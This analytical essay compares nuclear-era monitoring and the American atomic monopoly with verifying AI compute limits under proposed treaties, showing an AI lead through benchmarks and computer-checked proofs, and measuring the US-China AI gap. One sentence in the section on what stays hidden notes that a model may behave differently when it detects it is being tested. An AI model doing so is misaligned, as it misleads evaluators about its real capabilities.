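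Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a much more detailed design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is an American group that thinks superhuman AI could well cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, which would mean giving up the American lead instead of using it. A government with more modest aims would still need much of the same accounting.

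The draft measures training in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It measures chips against Nvidia's H100, which can do up to 989 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. It bans new training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers may add up to 10^23 operations of further training to an existing model. For any run of more than 10^22 operations, they must hand over the code and data beforehand, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must approve the run in writing.

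Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared building. One standard rack of Nvidia's newer chips exceeds this limit. Within 120 days, each country must list its chips by location, type, serial number and how they are connected, and it must update the list at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so that nobody can report working chips as broken and keep using them.

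Chip accounting fits the plutonium equation fairly well. The first register is the opening stock, deliveries from the factory are receipts, and transfers and certified destruction are shipments. Chips come in whole numbers and, unlike plutonium, are not lost in a plant's pipes, so the balance should be exactly zero.

New chips would be the easiest entry to check, because few factories can make advanced ones. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, considers this much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. The opening stock is harder to check because smuggled chips have no accurate records, and countries that expected a treaty might hide some chips in advance. Scher and colleagues point out that the absolute number of hidden chips matters. If a country has enough for a dangerous training run, the danger remains even if they are only 1 per cent of the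 world's supply.

How well other countries could check the register depends on the size of the data centres. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 H100s from their buildings and electricity use, and can probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their own limit of 16 therefore relies heavily on each country's police and regulators, who can look through sales records and question technicians. This works if the government wants to find the chips, but if it is hiding them, other countries have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and demands for surprise inspections.

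*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) asks for less. It proposes that governments monitor chip shipments and keep inventories, as they do with bomb material, and add location features to chips, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Between the great powers, it relies on the threat of sabotage. This version is easier to start because a country can do much of it at home without a treaty, but it would not show a rival that the country was keeping to a limit on training.

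The great powers might also object to being inspected at all. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the IAEA's system has applied largely to regional powers, and great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. The nuclear-armed states that have made voluntary agreements with the IAEA choose which of their facilities are eligible for inspection. The best counterexample is START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty, under which American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But those inspectors counted weapons, while inspectors under MIRI's proposal would also read the code and data behind a country's new models.

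### From counting chips to counting work

A register of chips shows how much computing a country could do. To check whether the country has kept to a limit on training, inspectors also need to know how long the chips ran and what they were used for.

Suppose a developer wants to run a training job of 10^26 operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit. An H100 might perform 4×10^14 operations a second in practice, about 40 per cent of its maximum. The job would take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29,000 chips for 100 days, or about 8,000 for a year.

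Computing accounts are subject to errors similar to those in plutonium accounts. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year. If its records of chip use were wrong by 8 per cent, the error could hide the whole 10^26 run. Even a 1 per cent error could hide about 1.3×10^25 operations, nearly 13 times MIRI's limit. A 1 per cent error at the plutonium plant left ten significant quantities uncertain, so computing accounts would be no better in this respect. A computer can in principle log everything it does, whereas nobody can perfectly measure the plutonium in a waste tank, but it remains a problem whether a foreign inspector can trust the log.

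Inspectors could compare it with other evidence. A meter on the power supply shows whether the chips are busy, so it would be hard to pass off a large training run as idle time. The network also provides evidence, because the chips in a training run usually have to exchange a lot of data. MIRI's draft therefore treats chips in different places as a single group if fast connections join them. A developer might try to stay under the limit by spreading a run over many small sites. Barnett suggests looking for signs of this in internet traffic or restricting how much memory small sites may have, but admits that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

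None of this shows exactly what the chips are computing. MIRI's draft therefore starts by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, then moves to tamper-resistant monitoring built into the hardware once that is ready. Scher and colleagues expect the hardware to take another two to five years to develop if it must withstand secret cheating by a capable government. If neither side trusted the monitoring, Barnett notes, each could still switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. This would be simple to check, but the owners would lose every other use of the chips.

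### The dangerous amount keeps shrinking

The IAEA still uses the figures for uranium that it published in 1980. People argue about whether the figure for plutonium should be 8 kg or 4 kg, but the physics of a bomb does not change. AI developers, however, find better methods, so the amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability changes over time.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a better method, such as filtering bad material out of the training data, lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, or a higher ability with the same number. A fixed limit on training operations therefore permits better models every year, even if everyone obeys it.

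If efficiency improves threefold a year, the run that took 29,000 chips for 100 days will take about 3,200 chips two years later. Threefold is a common but uncertain estimate. It comes from a study of 231 language models built between 2012 and 2023, which found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites this study and uses a similar rate for the cost of running open-weight models, which it takes to fall by a factor of 3.22 a year (range 1.54 to 6.75) after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

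Some recent estimates for training are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less computing. The computing needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, though the paper calls this method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got its figure of 60 by tracking which model reached each level of ability with the least training computing, then averaging the results with subjective weights.

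The choice between these rates makes an enormous difference to a treaty. The table starts from 29,000 H100s and keeps the length of the run at 100 days:

| Improvement per year | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years | Time until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9,600 | 3,200 | 5.2 years |
| 10 times | 2,900 | 290 | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 480 | 8 | 1.4 years |

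At the lowest rate, inspectors would have several years before the run could fit in a building they would struggle to find. At the highest rate, it would fit under MIRI's 16-chip limit within two years, and the register would not include the chips.

The highest rate may not continue under a treaty, because it describes developers who are catching up with a level that someone else has already reached. Some of them may have learned from the leader's models through distillation, which would be less useful if nobody was allowed to train a better model to copy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also argues that much of the measured progress came from using more computing. It estimates that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a better balance between model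 size and the amount of data. Both bring larger savings in larger training runs. If this is right, a limit on training would itself slow efficiency gains, and a cheat with a small cluster would gain less than the table suggests.

Even if the computing needed for a given capability falls only threefold each year, thresholds are hard to keep current. MIRI's draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, though they dislike this part of their plan, because otherwise inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress also comes in jumps that cannot be built into a schedule of falling thresholds. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computing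 by a factor of 7.2.

To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so governments may be able to track them. But the accounts would then depend on watching people as well as chips, and Barnett warns that watching people would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

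### Training, running and leaving no trace

A limit on training makes most sense if a model's abilities come from training. This was largely true when Shavit and Baker wrote, but it is less true now. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses computing that does not count as training. MIRI's draft does not limit this use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Barnett thinks this weakness may be manageable if dangerous results take so much computing that only large, monitored data centres can produce them.

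Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and serving customers harder to see. A model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour what worked. The draft counts this as training, which settles the legal question. But much of the computing may go into the attempts, during which the chips do the same sort of work as when the model answers customers. An inspector who can measure only power use and network traffic might struggle to tell the two apart.

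Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of a few chips can then run it. By contrast, a state that wants ten times as many bombs needs roughly ten times as much plutonium. A computing threshold can help prevent developers from making a dangerous model. But once the model exists, inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips able to run it, and they could not confirm that its owner had deleted every copy.

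Computation also leaves no physical trace on a chip. An IAEA inspector who arrives years late may still find particles of enriched uranium on a wall, but an H100 used for a forbidden training run last summer looks the same as one used to answer users' questions. Telling them apart requires a record that the chip's owner could not alter. Shavit's snapshots were meant to provide this record, but they would only cover work done after the chips started saving them.

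## Showing that a lead exists

Chip registers and training logs could tell a rival roughly how much computing another country has used, but not how good the resulting models are. A leader can bargain by giving up or sharing part of its advantage only if the other side thinks the advantage is real. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's definition of deterrence as capability multiplied by will and by the opponent's belief in both. Because the terms are multiplied, even an enormous capability deters nobody if nobody believes in it. A rival also won't accept inspections in return for protection from something it doubts exists.

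### What the United States showed and what it hid

Nobody doubted after August 1945 that the United States had the bomb. Physicists in several countries already understood fission and the principles of separating uranium isotopes, but they did not know whether anyone could turn this knowledge into a usable weapon. Hiroshima answered that question, and an article published by the IAEA calls the answer "the great disclosure". The explosion that proved the American lead also showed every other government that a bomb programme would not be a waste of money.

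Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of the bomb. The Nuclear Museum notes its awkward mixture of openness and secrecy. The report showed that a large industry had produced the two bombs, which made the American lead more convincing, but it also gave Soviet readers a guide to the work. Soviet translators studied the report so carefully that they noticed small differences between editions.

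In July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech to the United Nations, the US military exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The operation used 242 ships, 156 aircraft and 42,000 people, according to the National Park Service. The main purpose of the tests was to learn what atomic weapons did to ships, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff had decided from the start to publicise them and admit the foreign press, as the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* explains. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) counts 168 journalists and observers from eleven nations. The Soviet Union sent a geologist who had prospected for uranium, a physicist and a reporter for a naval periodical. Oppenheimer had advised Truman against the tests, arguing that calculations and models would give more useful information for much less money.

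The display did not visibly help the negotiations. Stalin already believed that the bomb worked, and had responded to Hiroshima by ordering the Soviet Union to build its own.

The United States had at least nine atomic bombs at the end of June 1946, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, and used two of them at Bikini. On 3 April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission briefed Truman from a document that left the size of the stockpile blank. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield* that David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, supplied the number aloud. There were probably enough parts for seven bombs. The next sentence Truman read was "None of these bombs is assembled." The civilian teams that knew how to assemble them had broken up, and the soldiers due to replace those teams had not finished training.

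The US stockpile reached 13 bombs by the end of June 1947, but Norris and colleagues describe the standard model as a poor weapon because it was too big and heavy, took a long time to assemble and had a weak tail. Tests in the spring of 1948 proved designs that got more energy from the same material, and the first mass-produced bomb followed in March 1949, five months before the first Soviet test.

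American negotiators had therefore spent 1946 offering to give up an arsenal when even their own president did not know how small it was. Congress knew little more. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer.

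Secrecy about the number of American atomic bombs in 1947 kept other countries from learning that the United States was weaker than they thought. If a front-runner in AI keeps its best model secret, other countries may instead think it is less powerful than it is.

Washington also worried about whether the Soviets believed it would use the bomb. In May 1948, after a briefing on the new bomb designs, Truman wished that "Stalin and his boys" could see one of the bombs explode, because then there would be no question of another war (Wellerstein 2025). A policy paper that September warned against giving the Soviets the slightest reason to think the United States might not use the bomb. But in private, Truman kept telling officials that he never wanted to order its use again.

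### How the end of the monopoly came to light

A leader also needs to know when its lead has ended. American intelligence estimates in 1948 and 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and CIA analysts repeated that date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested one.

The Air Force had already found the evidence, as Burr (2009) reconstructs in a collection of declassified documents. On 3 September a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them when it landed. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. More flights followed, including British ones north of Scotland, and the US Navy found debris in rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. Chemists established that the material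 came from a recent plutonium explosion, and meteorologists traced the air's path to date the explosion to between 27 and 29 August. Truman announced it on 23 September without explaining how he knew.

The Americans might have missed the first Soviet test if it had happened a year earlier. In December 1947, a panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" that anyone could detect distant tests with the available instruments, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. The surveillance network began operating routinely only in the spring of 1949.

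Stalin wanted to keep the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, secret so that the United States would not speed up its own programme. His fear was justified, since the discovery of the test helped to prompt NSC 68, an American policy paper of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. After Truman revealed the test, the Soviet government did not admit that it had recently carried one out and tried to suggest that it had had the bomb since 1947. A follower may thus have reason to hide its progress while it is catching up and to exaggerate it afterwards.

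An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that advanced AI is unlikely to have any equivalent of the filters that collected radioactive evidence of the Soviet bomb. A rival's AI could cross an important threshold inside a data centre without releasing anything for a foreign government to collect. Some senior Americans refused to believe in the Soviet bomb even with the radioactive evidence, and people might argue for a long time over whether an AI had crossed such a threshold.

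### What an AI developer can show

The simplest way for a developer to show what its models can do is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. A rival can repeat the test on any model it can rent or download, so it would soon discover a false claim about a released model. For an unreleased model, the rival has only the developer's word. Even a true score can mislead if the questions were in the training data or if the developer publishes only its best results.

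Government evaluations are harder to dismiss because the tester is not selling the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's newest models against simulated company networks with their safeguards switched off. The results may satisfy an ally, but Chinese officials have little reason to trust a British institute's findings about an American model, especially if they cannot repeat the test.

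Rivals can learn more from products. Millions of customers, who can include foreign engineers, soon find out what a model can and cannot do. But a company sells only the models it can afford to run and is willing to release, and these may be much less capable than its best.

Solutions to famous mathematical problems that a computer can check have given AI developers another kind of evidence since 2026. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published the proof that October, as it explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). It also published a version in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. Anyone can check this version on their own computer, so a mathematician in Beijing does not have to trust OpenAI. Somebody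 still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture.

An AI model's proof of an open mathematical problem is unusually good evidence of a lead. The model cannot have memorised the answer, because nobody had one. The published proof does not disclose the weights, the training method or the number of chips, so rivals can see the result without learning how to build the system. A proof can also reveal the abilities of a model that is not on sale. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how Anthropic settled that decades-old question with an internal model in December.

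A proof does not show how many attempts failed first, how much computing the successful one took or how much people helped. Mathematical results are also exceptionally easy to check, whereas nobody can run a program to confirm that a model would plan a good military campaign. A proof also shows other developers that AI can produce such a result, much as Hiroshima showed other states, on a larger scale, that an atomic bomb could be built.

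### What stays out of sight

From this evidence, a rival can therefore be fairly sure of some of the leader's capabilities, but never that it has seen them all. If a model solves a new problem under fair conditions, it can do at least that. If it fails, the tester may have used poor instructions, given it too little time or left out software that would have helped. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a government that wanted to look weak could submit an inferior version.

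Knowing what a model can do still does not show how much power it gives its owner. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even an AI far beyond today's would give a country much leverage over a nuclear-armed rival. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, with a plan it could never rehearse, while the rival could hide or move them. Fearon thinks the largest military effect may go to whichever country best uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient, which would depend more on politics and organisation than on the model.

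The Modern War Institute essay contrasts Hiroshima, whose effects were immediate and visible to everyone, with general technologies such as electricity, which took decades to spread through economies. A country could have the best AI models and still be slow to put them to use. Its rival might believe every published score and still conclude that it did not need to make concessions yet.

But rivals can also overestimate a lead. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that expectations about advanced AI matter more for the risk of an attack than the actual state of the technology. A rival that wrongly thought the leader was about to become unbeatable might attack its data centres to stop it. A very impressive demonstration could therefore cause a crisis instead of a negotiation.

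### Revealing and concealing

Military planners have faced a version of this choice for decades. Some capabilities, unlike tanks, stop working once the enemy understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept these methods secret, so they did little to impress Soviet leaders. When a spy ring gave them away, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. Announcing such a capability without proof is safer, but the other side will probably think it is a bluff.

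Green and Long suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability ask whether it could replace the capability and how easily the rival could respond. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly developed a way to interfere with the Soviet military's command systems. It had no substitute, and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly cheaply, so it made sense to keep the capability secret. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long find that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they can replace it and the rival cannot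 easily respond.

The two tests give different results for different AI secrets. A software flaw is easy to counter, because the software's owner can patch it as soon as they learn of it. But a leader whose models find hundreds of flaws can disclose a few, let the rival confirm that they are real, and still be able to find more. These disclosures would also make the rival's software safer, which would be a sensible first step for a leader that wants to offer defensive AI services. A training method is harder to reveal safely, because once a developer has described it well enough to convince an expert, the expert can use it, and the developer may not have another as good.

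The leader can sometimes show that a capability works without revealing how. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false information about how. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Computer-checked proofs can also show a capability without revealing how it works, and they require no deception. Anthropic and OpenAI were more guarded in December 2026, when they jointly announced that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography but did not name the algorithms.

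A rival will not take every disclosure at face value. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, observes that a state may reveal part of a capability to make competitors spend money defending against something they only half understand. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, lists battlefield weakness as one reason to reveal a secret weapon in a crisis.

Too much secrecy also harms the country that keeps it. Green and Long describe American war games in which most players knew only that the secret programmes were supposed to work. One participant called the programmes "magic pixie dust". People who know so little about their own side's advantage are badly placed to bargain with it, as Truman was in 1946. The problem could be worse with AI, since the people who know most about an unreleased model work for a company.

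### Whether uncertainty makes a deal more likely

Uncertainty about who is ahead could help or hinder bargaining. Sarah Kreps, in her essay in Kreps et al., thinks the uncertain period before very advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous one, because states that cannot tell what a rival has or intends will assume the worst. She points to the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly. She would prefer AI to develop quickly, and openly enough for governments to follow one another's progress.

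Her argument depends on that openness, and she acknowledges that a state which reveals more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, objects to the speed because developers already cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and faster competition would give them more reason to.

Drexler takes nearly the opposite view in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. Experts disagree about what current systems can do, and automated research makes the next steps harder to predict. States do not know what their rivals have developed or stolen, or what their own secret programmes have missed. Chinese hackers spent years inside American infrastructure before anyone discovered them in 2023. Even a country in the lead could not be sure that its AI would work in a war against an opponent that also used AI. No government can therefore be justifiably confident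 of winning, which Drexler thinks should push governments towards cooperation.

He also thinks clarity could be dangerous. A country certain it was losing might see a threat to its existence and take desperate measures. It might even set off a nuclear explosion at high altitude off the leading country's coast, which could burn out unprotected data centres far inland. A country still unsure of the result has a reason to wait.

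A bargaining example helps clarify the disagreement. Suppose two countries are competing for a prize worth 100, and racing would cost each of them 10. If both think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 from the race and will refuse any smaller share. Their demands add up to 120, so no deal is possible. If both think their chances are even, each will settle for 40, which leaves 20 to bargain over. A deal is also possible if both agree that one has an 80 per cent chance, because the leader will want at least 70 and the other will accept 10.

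In this example the obstacle is that both sides are overconfident. Uncertainty helps if it makes them humbler, as Drexler hopes, but hurts if each side fills the gaps in its knowledge with guesses that favour itself. American officials did this in 1946, when they could not see the Soviet programme and many concluded that they had plenty of time.

Uncertainty can also make a cautious government race harder in case it is behind. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that doubts about the nuclear balance will encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but also make a first strike less tempting. A government could be too unsure of its position to attack and still be unwilling to slow down.

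Even a government that wanted a deal would need to know whether the other side was keeping it, so uncertainty about compliance is harmful. Drexler proposes "structured transparency", in which each side lets the other verify agreed facts about its systems while hiding the rest. He suggests starting with joint work on verification methods and safety standards, which would not commit either side to giving up its position. States could keep competing for a while and turn to defence later, once AI had made trustworthy software and large-scale production of defensive equipment possible. The leader would not have to prove exactly how far ahead it was. But each side would have to stay unsure of winning until verification was ready, and Drexler acknowledges that one of them might pull decisively ahead before then.

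## How long the lead lasts: four years then, months now

Drexler's advice to wait for better verification suits only a leader that will still be ahead when the verification is ready. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for a little over four years, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Most estimates put the American lead over China in AI during 2026 at two to nine months. Experts have misjudged both leads, usually by overestimating how long they would last.

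### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

In 1945 Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build an atomic bomb. Many of the bomb's scientists said three to five, and Bush and Conant had said four before the first bomb was tested. In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb fourteen months after that estimate.

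The scientists did better partly because they started from their own experience. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years, and it had to try several ways of making bomb material without knowing whether any would work. After Hiroshima and the Smyth Report, a follower could avoid most of that uncertainty. Groves was counting on Western control of cheap uranium and on the backwardness of Soviet industry, and he did not allow for how much information Soviet spies had already sent home. CIA analysts knew very little about the Soviet programme and guessed its pace partly from how much uranium they thought it could get.

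Forecasts have overestimated America's AI lead over China. When the United States introduced its chip controls in late 2022, some experts thought American AI was three years or more ahead (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The longest gap Epoch AI has measured since then is 14 months. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best American model of June 2026, until early 2027. But in July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which some people thought came close.

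### Turning scores into months

A bomb test either works or fails, so historians can date the end of the atomic monopoly to the day. AI models improve gradually, and no single event shows that a follower has caught up. Researchers therefore measure the lead by scoring all the models on one scale and finding when the leader passed the follower's current score.

By Epoch AI's estimate, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the single score that best predicts its results. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5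 at 150. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no more than one point better. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

The same rule, applied to Epoch AI's more recent scores, gives these gaps for four of the Chinese models that set national records in 2026:

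| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Score | First American model more than a point better | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December 2025) | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 4.4 months |

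These gaps are measured on the day the follower releases a model, when they are smallest. The gap then grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese model appears. On 15 July 2026 it was 7.1 months, and the release of Kimi K3 cut it to 4.4 overnight. Correct measurements taken just before and just after a big release can therefore differ by nearly three months.

### Eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

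The US government makes its own estimates through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

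so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro came out closest to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

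DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks it chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, although the company estimated a lag of three to six months, according to crypto.news. CAISI replies that it settled on its tests before seeing any results, and that two of them were not public, which would have made them hard to train for. V4 Pro got 90 per cent on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, it got 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to famous benchmarks, but scores on the older tests are also near the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap to show.

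A sceptic could object that outsiders cannot repeat a private test, and that the Commerce Department also runs the export controls whose success depends on China being behind. Epoch AI's scores give CAISI some independent support, since they put V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5. But the size of the lag depends on the counting rule. V4 Pro was 8.5 months behind measured from GPT-5's release, but only 6.5 months behind under Epoch AI's one-point tolerance, which counts the two models as equal. China's lag was also shorter than DeepSeek's, because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and it was only five months behind on the same scale.

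### Gaps in per cent

The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, that put the US lead over China at an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent by October. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 had the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March.

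Percentages like these make a lead look smaller than it is. On Epoch AI's scale, Fable 5 is 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, or 3.2 per cent. But the scale has no natural zero. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would become 8.2 per cent with no change in the models. The percentage of tasks solved does have a real zero, but the gap between two models shrinks as both approach 100. A falling percentage gap may still show that China is catching up, but it doesn't show how long closing the rest of the gap will take.

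### The dispute over Kimi K3

When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought the model overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. The newsletter Interconnects more cautiously guessed that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

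The most detailed reply was *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model, on 19 of them, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 measured vision or work as an agent, and none seriously tested mathematics, cybersecurity or biology.

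scaling01 then calculated the lag on two indexes. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and on its index the model was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's index the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The lower figure counts from the release of the next better American model, and the upper one from the release of the last one that Kimi K3 had beaten. scaling01 used a preliminary score of 155.5. Epoch AI later raised it to 157.3, which falls between the same two American models, so the answer did not change.

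scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index because Artificial Analysis chooses its own weights and gives 58 per cent to agent work and short coding problems. That is a reasonable argument if the question is general ability. A company choosing a model for office work might prefer the other index, and the choice between them matters more here than any uncertainty in the scores.

American developers soon moved ahead again. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind new models from four American companies (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). Later that month, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead.

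Estimates since then disagree as widely as before. In October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as putting the gap at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's first success. Zhang leads a Chinese AI institute and China Daily is state-owned, so both have some reason to prefer a small number. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened export controls and acted against distillation. Both estimates could be right if the controls start to work, since Zhang was describing the present gap and Ahmed a possible future one.

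### Open and closed models

Most of the best Chinese models have open weights, while most of the best American ones are closed. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore similar to the gap between the countries, but it measures how soon anyone can download a model as capable as those only a few companies have today.

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one. Since reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. Simple division gives

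*8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months*

Yet Epoch AI reports a lag of only four months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. Every score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If an open model beats a closed model in at least 5 per cent of these trials, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. An open model can therefore count as matching a more recent closed model that is probably a little better. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would be six months.

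That leaves a difference of about one month to explain. The 8-point gap could be anywhere from 7 to 11 points, which would give six to nine months. The division also assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, but it jumps when companies release new models. The rate of 14 points a year is itself an average over nearly two years. From October 2025 to April 2026 the frontier rose at about 21 points a year, a rate at which a leader covers 8 points in under five months. Before reasoning models the rate was 6 points a year, and 8 points would have taken 16 months. So the gap measured in months can shrink while the follower stays just as far behind in ability.

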